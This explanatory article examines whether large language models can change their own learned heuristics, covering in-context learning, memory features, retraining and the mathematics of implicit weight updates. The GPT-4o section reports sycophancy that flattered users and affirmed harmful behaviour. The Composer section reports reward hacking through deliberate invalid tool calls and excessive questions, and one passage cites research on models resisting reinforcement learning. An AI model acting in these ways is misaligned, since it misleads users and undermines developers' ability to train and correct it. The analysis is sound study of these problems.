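# Whether Large Language Models Can Modify Their Own Learned Heuristics

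## What counts as a model changing its own heuristics

Whether a large language model can modify its own learned heuristics depends both on the facts about the particular system and on what counts as modifying them. Heuristics are rules of thumb that work often but not always, and a model acquires many of them when its developer trains it on a very large body of text. Developers generally hold that these heuristics stay the same once the model is in use. To users, however, they can appear to change, because a chatbot may drop a habit after a complaint or reply that it has learned.

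A user who is tired of em dashes might ask a chatbot to stop using them. The chatbot might apologise, write without dashes for the rest of the chat, and say that it has learned. OpenAI's ChatGPT used to keep using em dashes even after users told it not to, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. On 14 November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that it would now comply with users who put the request into their custom instructions, a box in the settings. Digital Trends cautioned that a request typed into the chat might still fail. In *AI doesn't really 'learn'*, Riemer and Peter (2025) observe that AI systems often confidently tell users that they are learning systems, a claim Riemer and Peter think rests on a misconception.

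### How a model produces an answer

The model takes in the text so far as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 100,000. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and ends by giving every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, sets this out as an equation, which in simplified notation reads:

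probabilities of the next token = softmax((W · h + b) / τ), where h = f(context; θ)

Softmax turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. The temperature τ controls how strongly those probabilities favor the highest scores. The other symbols correspond to three terms central to the subject.

The weights (θ, W and b) are the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. A large model has billions of them. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one answer to the next. The activations are the temporary values that the model computes between input and output. The last of these is h, a list of 4,096 numbers in some versions of Meta's openly released Llama 3. During a chat, the program stores some activations to avoid recomputing them, but the weights and the text completely determine them. The context is all the text that the model receives for one answer: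 the developer's hidden instructions, any saved notes, and the conversation so far. Its maximum length is typically around 100,000 tokens, according to Krishnamurthy, though some commercial models now accept a million or more.

At a fixed temperature, a model's next-token probabilities depend only on its weights and its context. So when a model starts to behave differently, either the text it receives has changed, its weights have changed, or random sampling has produced a different result. Because sampling is random, one paragraph without a dash is weak evidence that the model has become less likely to use dashes.

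Pre-training largely determines the model's weights. The developer runs the model over roughly one to twenty trillion tokens and adjusts every weight in many small steps to raise the probability of the token that came next. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the answers are scored, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on people's rankings of answers, or from a program that checks a sum or runs code. In each case, a training procedure outside the model calculates the change, and the developer decides when to run it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, points out that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights.

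### What a learned heuristic looks like

A model learns its heuristics during training and stores them in its weights, so researchers have to analyse the weights to find them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) for simple sums in four openly available models, the largest with 70 billion weights. They wanted to know whether the models had learned a general procedure, like the column method that children learn, or had memorised answers.

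The researchers mainly used activation patching, in which they ran the model on one sum, replaced a single activation with its value from a different sum, and measured how much the answer changed. They applied this to individual neurons (units in a layer, each with one number as its activation) and found that about 200 per layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to get the sums right.

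Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the top neurons to simple rules. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number, a particular remainder, or a pattern of digits. The model answers 158 because many neurons each add a little to that number's score, and no single neuron determines the result. They called this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics", something between an algorithm and a memorised table.

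They then switched off all the neurons of one rule type at a time. Accuracy on the sums that the rule applied to fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and fell less on other sums. This shows that the model uses these rules, and that they overlap enough for it to usually answer correctly without one type. When the model got a sum wrong, it had rules that applied, but they promoted the right answer too weakly. The researchers also looked at versions of one model, Pythia-6.9B, saved during training, and found that the final set of rules formed gradually from early on. One weakness is that people chose the categories of rule, so any pattern they didn't think of would have been counted in the unexplained 9%.

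Work since 2024 has found more order in the bag of heuristics. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other computing its last digit. When asked how it did the sum, the model describes carrying the one. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models place numbers on a helix and add them by manipulating it. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. In their illustration, they take 347 + 231 = 578 and overwrite the units group with its activations from 261 + 512 = 773, which changes the answer to 573. On Llama 3 8B, such a swap changed only the intended digit in 33% to 68.5% of additions, depending on the digit. This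 is good evidence for the grouping, but it also shows that the groups are not the whole mechanism.

The tidiest result so far comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as what month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, computes 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plainer account of the work, explains that the model adds 6 and 8 by computing the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers in parallel, which together identify 14. This looks much more like a reusable procedure than a loose collection of rules. However, the result covers only one model, and the researchers had to amplify the signal to ten times its natural strength to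 steer the model's answers through these remainders.

Models also still use rules of thumb. A model that writes a sum from left to right must choose the first digit before it has worked out whether there will be a carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) shows that models handle this by looking one digit ahead. This works fairly well for two numbers, but it breaks down when carries cascade. In 445 + 355, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer is 8 only because of the carry from the units. The shortcut fails when there are several numbers to add. *Close enough?* (October 2026), a paper on multiplication errors, still lists the wave, digit and helix accounts side by side and treats them as partly compatible. The dispute matters less here because all these accounts place the mechanism in weights that were set in training, before the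 model was asked anything.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama-3-8B the same kinds of multiplication in three forms. With identical weights throughout, it got 75% right in symbols, 97% in Python code and 65% as word problems. A shared set of neurons handled all three forms. When the model succeeded in one form and failed in another, the researchers copied those neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. So when a user rewrites a failed word problem as code and gets the right answer, the new wording has produced activations that use a rule the model already had, though the user could easily conclude that the model had just learned something.

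### Four routes to a change after release

The ordinary way to change a model's behaviour is through its context. What a user types becomes input to every later answer in that chat, so a correction or a worked example can change the model's behaviour immediately without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The developer's hidden instructions work the same way, and rewriting them can change a chatbot's behaviour for everyone overnight.

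Saved text carries the effect into later chats. The product keeps facts about the user in a separate database and invisibly inserts them into the prompt. Riemer and Peter call this a "trick" because the model itself doesn't change. Transformer compares it to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Custom instructions work the same way, except that the user writes the text.

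A system can also change its weights while in use. Titans, a design that Google published in December 2024, runs a small memory module beside the main model. The module updates its own weights whenever the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Confining updates to the module limits the damage from catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old knowledge when new training overwrites the weights that held it. Updating during use can also pose a security risk. Transformer notes that if a model updated on every piece of user feedback, bad actors could easily push it into racism.

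Finally, the developer can retrain the model. Training from scratch is slow and expensive, so companies often use fine-tuning, or a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Google lets business customers fine-tune its Gemini models, so the developer may be a firm building on another company's model. Retraining produces a new version of the model, even if the product keeps its name.

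### Three questions to ask of any change

A behaviour that seems new may only have been selected from what training had supplied. A useful check is whether the model would do the same thing if a user asked for it in other words, without teaching it. If it would, the behaviour is probably not new. Some cases are hard to classify, such as when a user invents a notation and defines it in the chat. The rule is new to the model, but the model could already follow stated definitions.

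A change to a model's heuristics may last until the chat ends, until someone deletes a saved note, or until the next version of the model. Reach matters as well as duration, since a saved note affects one account and a retrained model affects everyone who uses it.

The phrase "the model changed itself" does not distinguish who or what starts a change, who designs it, and who approves it. When a module like the one in Titans updates, a surprising input starts the change, engineers designed the update rule long before, and nobody approves the individual step. When a chatbot writes a note about a user's tastes, the model may start the change and choose the words, but the company designed the format.

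In the strictest sense, a model has modified its own learned heuristic only if its weights now contain a rule that training had not put there, the rule persists after the prompting text is removed, and the model at least initiated and designed the change. Claims that a model has modified its heuristics in a weaker sense can still be true and important.

### The em dashes again

Each route gives the user the same dash-free chat and a different account of what happened.

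| Route | Is it new? | How long does it last? | Who starts, designs and approves it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context | No: the request selects a style the model could already produce | Until the chat ends or the request drops out of the context | The user starts it and words it; it needs no further approval |
| Saved text | No: the same request returns in every chat | Until someone edits or deletes the note | The user or the chatbot writes the note; the company designed the storage |
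| Weights changed in use | Partly: the pull towards dashes weakens | Until later updates overwrite it or the operator resets it | The complaint starts it; engineers designed the update rule; nobody approves the single step |
| Retraining | Partly: the default style changes | As long as that version is in service, for all its users | The developer does all of it |

Even a weight change that makes a model avoid dashes without being asked counts at most partly as the model changing its own heuristics, because the model could always avoid them when asked.

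In this case, the context is by far the most likely explanation. Transformer describes the weights of leading models as frozen once they are deployed, and a developer does not retrain a model in the middle of someone's chat. The chatbot's statement that it has learned doesn't help identify the cause, because it would read the same whatever the cause was. A better test is to clear the saved notes and custom instructions, open a new chat and ask for a few pages of prose. If the dashes come back, the correction was only in the context. If they stay away, the weights may have changed or the developer may have rewritten the hidden instructions, and the user cannot tell which from the chat alone.

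## What developers say about learning after release, and what their products do

OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (version of 13 March 2026) that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless the user opts out. The sentence was still there in August. However, one user on OpenAI's forum writes in the thread *Does chatgpt learn from previous conversations?* that "None of the OpenAI GPT models learn from previous conversations."

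Both answers can be right, because "it does not learn from your chats" combines three claims: that the weights stay the same during a chat, that nothing carries over to the next chat, and that chats have no effect on later models. For ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, the first claim is very probably always true. The other two are true only under certain settings, which are often not the defaults.

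### The weights during a chat

OpenAI's and Anthropic's help articles on training imply that the weights stay fixed during a chat, but don't quite state it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* comes closest, explaining that training adjusts the weights a little at a time and that to answer a request "the model uses these learned weights to predict and create new content". Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* similarly says that models have no access to the original data "once the models have been trained". Both descriptions put learning before use, but neither rules out a small adjustment in the middle of a chat.

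The way these products run is better evidence. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If their chats immediately changed a shared set of weights, one person's correction would show up in strangers' answers. To avoid that, OpenAI would have to keep a separate set of weight changes for every user, and nothing in its descriptions of ChatGPT suggests that it does. OpenAI describes training, testing and launching updates to ChatGPT's models as separate stages run by its staff.

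A user's correction can improve Claude's next reply because the correction is in the context, so the improvement does not contradict what Anthropic says about learning after release.

### What carries over to the next chat

When memory is on, a lot of information carries over from one conversation to the next. The late October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources for a reply. The model receives all of this as text in its context.

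ChatGPT can save memories without being asked. Originally it did so only during a conversation, and usually on a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 OpenAI added a process it calls dreaming, in which ChatGPT goes through the chat history in the background and picks out what to keep. A change in ChatGPT's behavior that seems spontaneous may therefore come from a remark the user made weeks ago and has forgotten.

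This complicates the em dash test, which was to clear the saved notes and start a new chat. Deleting a saved memory doesn't delete the chat it came from, which ChatGPT may still consult, and deleting the chat can leave the saved memory in place. Users also can't rely on checking what ChatGPT has stored, because OpenAI warns that the memory summary may omit details and that the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that influenced it.

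A temporary chat without personalisation is a cleaner test because it uses no memories or custom instructions and creates no memories, although OpenAI reserves the right to use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations. The user has to choose the right kind, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 27 August 2026 announced a personalised temporary chat that uses existing memories. OpenAI's March article on training still describes the older rule, under which temporary chats never used memories.

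Claude gained a similar feature more recently. *Anthropic gives Claude a real memory and lets users edit it directly* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that Anthropic first let Claude recall past conversations in August 2025 and began extending a fuller version to all paying subscribers that October. Claude's settings for searching old chats and for generating memories from them are both on by default, according to Syracuse University's guide for staff and students, *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it*. The claim that "nothing carries over" is therefore also false for ordinary Claude users who keep the default settings.

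The vocabulary makes it easy to confuse saved text with learning. In *"Learn from your chats" ChatGPT feature preview*, Willison shared a Reddit user's 2023 screenshot of what was presumably a trial setting. According to the screenshot, the user's GPT would "continually improve as you chat", and "Always code in Python" was an example of something to tell it. OpenAI had not announced the feature, so the screenshot is weak evidence about the product. But all the examples were facts or instructions that a program could store as text. OpenAI now uses "improve" differently in its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which controls whether OpenAI may train on a user's chats.

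### Whether chats train later models

According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* (early November 2026 version), data sharing for training is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can turn it off and keep their chat history. It is off by default for business, education and healthcare workspaces, and for programmers who use the models through OpenAI's API.

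Opting out of training applies only to new conversations, so it doesn't undo training that OpenAI has already done. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Whatever the setting, OpenAI may also use content from sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive security work. Voice conversations and the working environments of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, have separate controls.

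Anthropic lists four cases in which it may train on chats from its consumer plans: the user has allowed it, a safety system has flagged the conversation, the user has submitted the material (with the thumbs buttons, for instance), or the user has joined something like its Trusted Tester Program. Training on flagged conversations may only affect the models that Anthropic's safeguards team uses to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that the company doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude and stores rated conversations for up to five years. A support agent told the blogger Tim Boucher, apparently when Claude 2 was new, that Anthropic did not train on prompts and outputs by default. That older answer is still in circulation, but the current settings are a better guide.

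| Claim | ChatGPT | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights stay the same during a chat | Very probably true under all settings | Very probably true under all settings |
| Nothing carries over to the next chat | False with memory on; almost true in a temporary chat without personalisation | False under the default memory settings |
| Chats do not train later models | Personal accounts: not by default, and after opting out only with exceptions. Business accounts and API: true by default | True of incognito chats; otherwise it depends on the user's choice, with exceptions for rated and flagged chats and for testers |

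These terms describe what the companies may do, so a user can't tell from them whether a particular chat was used for training. OpenAI may train on remembered information as well as conversations, and Anthropic's terms also cover custom styles and conversation preferences. A request to avoid em dashes could start as an instruction, become a saved note, and later be a tiny part of the data used to train a new model.

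A later model trained on a user's chats is unlikely to connect them to that user. OpenAI writes that training on shared content makes its models "better at solving your specific problems", but it also says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training datasets. Anthropic removes the link between a chat and the user's account before using the chat for training. If Claude refers to something a user told it the day before, a memory feature is a far more plausible explanation than retraining.

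"The model doesn't learn from your chats" is most defensible if it means that the model's weights don't change during use. Listeners can easily hear it as a promise that the chatbot will behave the same way tomorrow as it did today, which no company makes. For example, OpenAI's release notes for 21 August 2026 list an update that makes ChatGPT take better account of the user's local time. Users didn't have to teach it this in a chat, and OpenAI didn't announce a new model with the update.

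### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chats can also change how a model behaves for everyone. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. Together they show how user ratings can change a model's weights when a developer uses them in training.

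OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such an update. It fine-tunes a pre-trained model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers with a set of reward signals. These include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

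For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a tenth of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.77 to 0.54. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal's scores have changed.

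It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its analysis an early assessment, says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and does not report a comparison run without the new signal. It also found that saved memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI gave a simpler explanation in its first post, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

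Users reported that ChatGPT flattered them and encouraged harmful behavior. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complains that the model called people brilliant and visionary, and quotes it as saying "You are divine and chosen". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report in which someone feigning an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them. OpenAI's own list of the model's sycophantic behaviors includes validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

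OpenAI had tested the update before launch and missed the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. If users tend to prefer agreeable answers, a test of their preferences will favour a sycophantic model for the same reason that the training did. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

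The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it edited ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden instructions given to the model, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

In less than a week, users had used a model with new weights, the same weights with new instructions, and then the old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o. Someone who had spent the weekend telling ChatGPT to stop flattering them might well have concluded on Tuesday that their requests had changed its behavior.

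OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the update. The update strengthened this existing tendency and made it part of the default behaviour, even for people who had never rated an answer. The stronger sycophancy lasted until OpenAI replaced the weights. Users rated the answers, probably thinking only of the one in front of them. OpenAI turned the ratings into a reward, decided how much they should count, and approved the launch. GPT-4o produced the answers but made none of these decisions.

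OpenAI kept using feedback afterwards. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

### Retraining every few hours

OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o came months apart. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has shortened the interval between updates to hours, which makes it much easier to see how users affect a model's weights.

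Its Tab model watches a programmer type and suggests the next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Cursor handles more than 400 million of these requests a day, so it has plenty of data on what people accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains on it. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

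0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and showing nothing otherwise. Nobody writes this rule into the model. Training pushes the weights towards it with a method called policy gradient, which estimates the direction of improvement from what users did:

∇J(θ) = average of [ R × ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the action the model took, π is the probability the model gave that action, R is the reward, and θ is the weights. The gradient ∇ is the direction to change the weights to increase the quantity after it. A positive reward makes the same action more likely in similar situations, and a negative reward makes it less likely.

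The formula is valid only if the actions come from the model that Cursor is adjusting. So each update makes the old data out of date, and Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect more. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. This is a change in the learned heuristic for when to interrupt, but the figures give little evidence about whether the suggestions themselves got better.

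Cursor now applies the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle they collect billions of tokens from live use, turn users' reactions into rewards, adjust all the weights, and run tests to check that the new version isn't worse. In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These effects are small, and the company measured them itself without giving margins of error. The measures are also close to what the training rewards, so they don't independently show that the code was better.

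Cursor users' chats do shape later models, and a new model may arrive before the end of the working day. The weights change only when Cursor releases a version. A programmer who rejects a bad edit and immediately gets a better one is seeing the effect of context or chance, because the rejection can't have changed the weights that quickly. If the better edit comes a few hours later, it is harder to be sure, because Cursor may have released a new version by then.

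### Whether a model can influence its own retraining

In reinforcement learning, a model always influences its own training, because it is trained on the answers it writes. The Composer team found two cases where this went wrong.

Composer often has to call tools to do things like read a file or run a command. At first the team discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, a proper attempt usually led to a penalty, while an invalid call led to none. Training therefore made proper attempts on those tasks less likely without discouraging invalid calls, so the share of invalid calls grew. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" that it could avoid a penalty this way and made invalid calls deliberately. The rewards are enough to explain the result without assuming that Composer had a plan. The team fixed the problem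 by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking the user a question instead. Asking is often right, so no single conversation looked wrong. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the share of replies with edits dropped steeply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

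Cursor didn't intend either habit, and no user asked for them. They arose from Composer's own outputs and were stored in its weights, so they would have persisted if the team had not intervened. Of all the changes in this section, these come closest to a model changing its own heuristics, but there is no evidence that the model initiated or designed them. Composer produced varied behaviour, and a training procedure designed by Cursor reinforced some of it.

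Models also contribute to training in ways that developers plan. OpenAI fine-tunes on some answers that existing models wrote, and also uses its models to generate synthetic training material. Claude has had a smaller part. In a 2025 copy of its *System prompts*, Anthropic instructs Claude to tell dissatisfied users about the thumbs-down button. If a user then presses it, the conversation goes to Anthropic, which may train on it. Claude's reply could thus help change a later Claude, but Anthropic wrote the instruction and decides what to do with the feedback.

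A model could in principle go further and behave differently during training to affect the outcome. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models can sometimes resist reinforcement learning, though the researchers had prepared the successful models to resist it.

### What outsiders can check

People outside these companies can observe what ChatGPT and Claude do, but they have to take the companies' explanations largely on trust. The name shown to users doesn't reliably identify the model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, all focused on personality and helpfulness, without changing its name. In October 2026, OpenAI's release notes announced changes to GPT-6 Pro, including better use of tools, again without a new name. According to the same month's notes, "GPT-6" in the chat tab refers to a model called Sol on the Plus plan and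 one called Luna on the Free plan. A user who cancels a Plus subscription may therefore find ChatGPT worse at some tasks even though neither model has changed.

OpenAI admitted that it didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that it included too little detail in its release notes. The forum user who complained about flattery also asked when people would be able to follow day-to-day changes in the model. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. This would help, but users would still be relying on OpenAI's description.

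System prompts are only partly public. Anthropic updates Claude's and publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about these prompts, objects that crucial portions remain unpublished. When he asked Claude about a passage missing from the public version, it described extra blocks of instructions for memory, past chats and other features. A chatbot's description of its own instructions is not strong evidence by itself, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it publishes a single version.

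Comparing Claude's app with its API can help show why its style changed. Anthropic's updates to the prompt in its apps don't apply to the API. If Claude's style changes overnight in the app but the same model's style doesn't change through the API, the likelier cause is the prompt or another part of the app. If the style changes in both, Anthropic has more likely replaced the weights. A convincing test needs many answers to the same questions from before and after the change, and even then it can only suggest the cause.

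Anyone can download an open-weight model and check whether its weights have changed by comparing hashes of the weights file. A hash is a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if any part of the file did. Two copies with the same hash have the same weights, whatever the files are named. To check a product this way, someone needs the weights it actually runs. Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, for example, starts from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, but Cursor has trained it further, so downloading Kimi doesn't reveal Composer's weights.

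A user running an open model on their own computer can also test whether its weights change during a chat. They compute a hash of the weight file, teach the model a made-up rule in conversation, confirm that it follows the rule, and compute the hash again. A program could in theory alter the weights in memory without changing the file, so a careful user would also compare the copy in memory before and after. If both are unchanged, the new behaviour must have come from the context.

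## The mathematics of learning from context with fixed weights

If a user teaches an open model a made-up rule and the hash of its weights stays the same, the rule must be acting through the context. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that the context affects a model's output exactly as a particular small change to its weights would. The paper calls this change an implicit update because the computer never makes it.

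### Attention and the feed-forward layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The lists of numbers that pass through the blocks are called vectors.

The attention layer lets a token take in information from the tokens before it. It computes a query vector from the current token, and a key vector and a value vector from every token so far. It takes the dot product of the query with each key to get a score, uses softmax to turn the scores into proportions, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions. The tokens whose keys match the query best contribute most to the result.

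The feed-forward layer works on one token's vector at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each neuron. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the results and combines them using a second matrix. The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied are in layers of this kind. The feed-forward layer has no access to earlier tokens, so the context can affect it only by changing the vector it receives.

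### The implicit update

Suppose the feed-forward layer receives the vector a when the model sees the current token alone, and a + d when the context comes before it. Then d is everything the context contributes at this point. With the context, the layer's first step gives:

W(a + d) = Wa + Wd

The aim is to get the same result from a alone by adding some matrix U to W. This requires Ua = Wd, and the following matrix does the job:

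U = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and |a|² is the squared length of a, which equals aᵀa. Multiplying U by a gives (Wd)(aᵀa) / |a|², which is just Wd. So:

(W + U)a = Wa + Wd = W(a + d)

The rest of the layer receives the same numbers either way, so it produces the same output. This holds as long as a is not zero.

For example, take W = [[1, 0], [0, 2]], a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). With the context, the layer receives a + d = (1, 1), which W turns into (1, 2). Since Wd = (0, 2) and |a|² = 1, U is the column (0, 2) times the row (1, 0), or [[0, 0], [2, 0]]. Then W + U is [[1, 0], [2, 2]], which also turns a into (1, 2).

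U has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, here Wd. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million entries, but two vectors of 4,096 numbers are enough to specify a rank-one change to it. U also has no effect on vectors at right angles to a. In the example, W and W + U both turn (0, 1) into (0, 2).

Other matrices would work too. Replacing the bottom right zero of U with any number still gives (1, 2), because the second entry of a is zero. Dherin and colleagues choose U because it is the smallest solution, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

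Real transformers have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. The context therefore also reaches the output without passing through W, so the full version of the theorem also adds d to the layer's final bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds to its result. With the changes to both W and the bias in every block, the identity holds for the whole stack.

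### Tests on small and full-size models

Because the identity is exact, an experiment is mainly useful for checking whether rounding errors build up over many layers. Dherin and colleagues tested this by training a small ten-layer transformer on linear regression. Each prompt gave examples of a hidden rule, in which y was a weighted sum of two inputs, and the model had to predict y for new inputs. They ran the model with the examples, then replaced the examples with the implicit updates and ran it again. The outputs of the blocks differed by about 0.000001.

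They also tested whether the implicit updates resemble learning. Using a one-layer model, they computed the update after each additional example and separately fine-tuned the same weight matrix on the same examples. Test error fell similarly in both cases, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. This is the paper's best evidence that the updates can be useful, but it comes from a tiny model trained for exactly this kind of task.

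When Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one token at a time, the updates stayed erratic instead of settling as examples accumulated. The identity holds for both designs, so it alone cannot explain why transformers learn better from examples.

The original theorem covered only the last token and the first block. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended it in December to every position, to later blocks, and to blocks with layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to keep its numbers in a standard range. The formula for U has the same form, but d is now the difference between the rescaled vectors. The paper's calculations closely matched the outputs of a five-layer transformer, again on linear regression.

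Each position needs its own update. Innocenti and Achour always compare with the final token on its own, so the update for an earlier position must also account for the difference between the two tokens. It makes the layer treat one token as if it were another, which shows how little the identity assumes about what the context does.

The models in these tests handled numbers rather than language. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) adapted the result to the designs of openly released language models such as Gemma, Llama and Falcon. Many of these have no final bias to absorb d, so the researchers changed other weights. They asked Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion weights, for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and, before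 generating each token, recomputed the weights to absorb the prompt and the forecast so far.

With 32-bit numbers, the modified model chose the same token as the original model every time. With the less precise 16-bit format common in practice, it matched on 87.5% of tokens, and a more numerically stable version of the update raised this to 100%. After any mismatch, the researchers replaced the modified model's token with the original's before continuing, so the percentages measure individual choices and don't show that the modified model could have written the whole forecast unaided.

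### Why the update does not last

U depends on a, so it is different for each token. Suppose the next token in the example above gives a = (2, 0), while the context still contributes d = (0, 1). The correct result is now W(2, 1) = (2, 2), but applying W plus the old U to a gives (2, 4). The right update for this token is [[0, 0], [1, 0]], half the size of the previous one. If the user opens a new chat, the context contributes nothing, so d and U are both zero.

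Researchers can combine many of these temporary updates into one lasting change that approximates them. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, ran Gemma 3 1B on example inputs with and without an instruction. They used least squares to find the single set of weight changes that best reproduced the instruction's effect across the examples, then wrote these changes into the model.

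| Task | Accuracy with the instruction | Accuracy with changed weights and no instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding or multiplying short lists of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up entries in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

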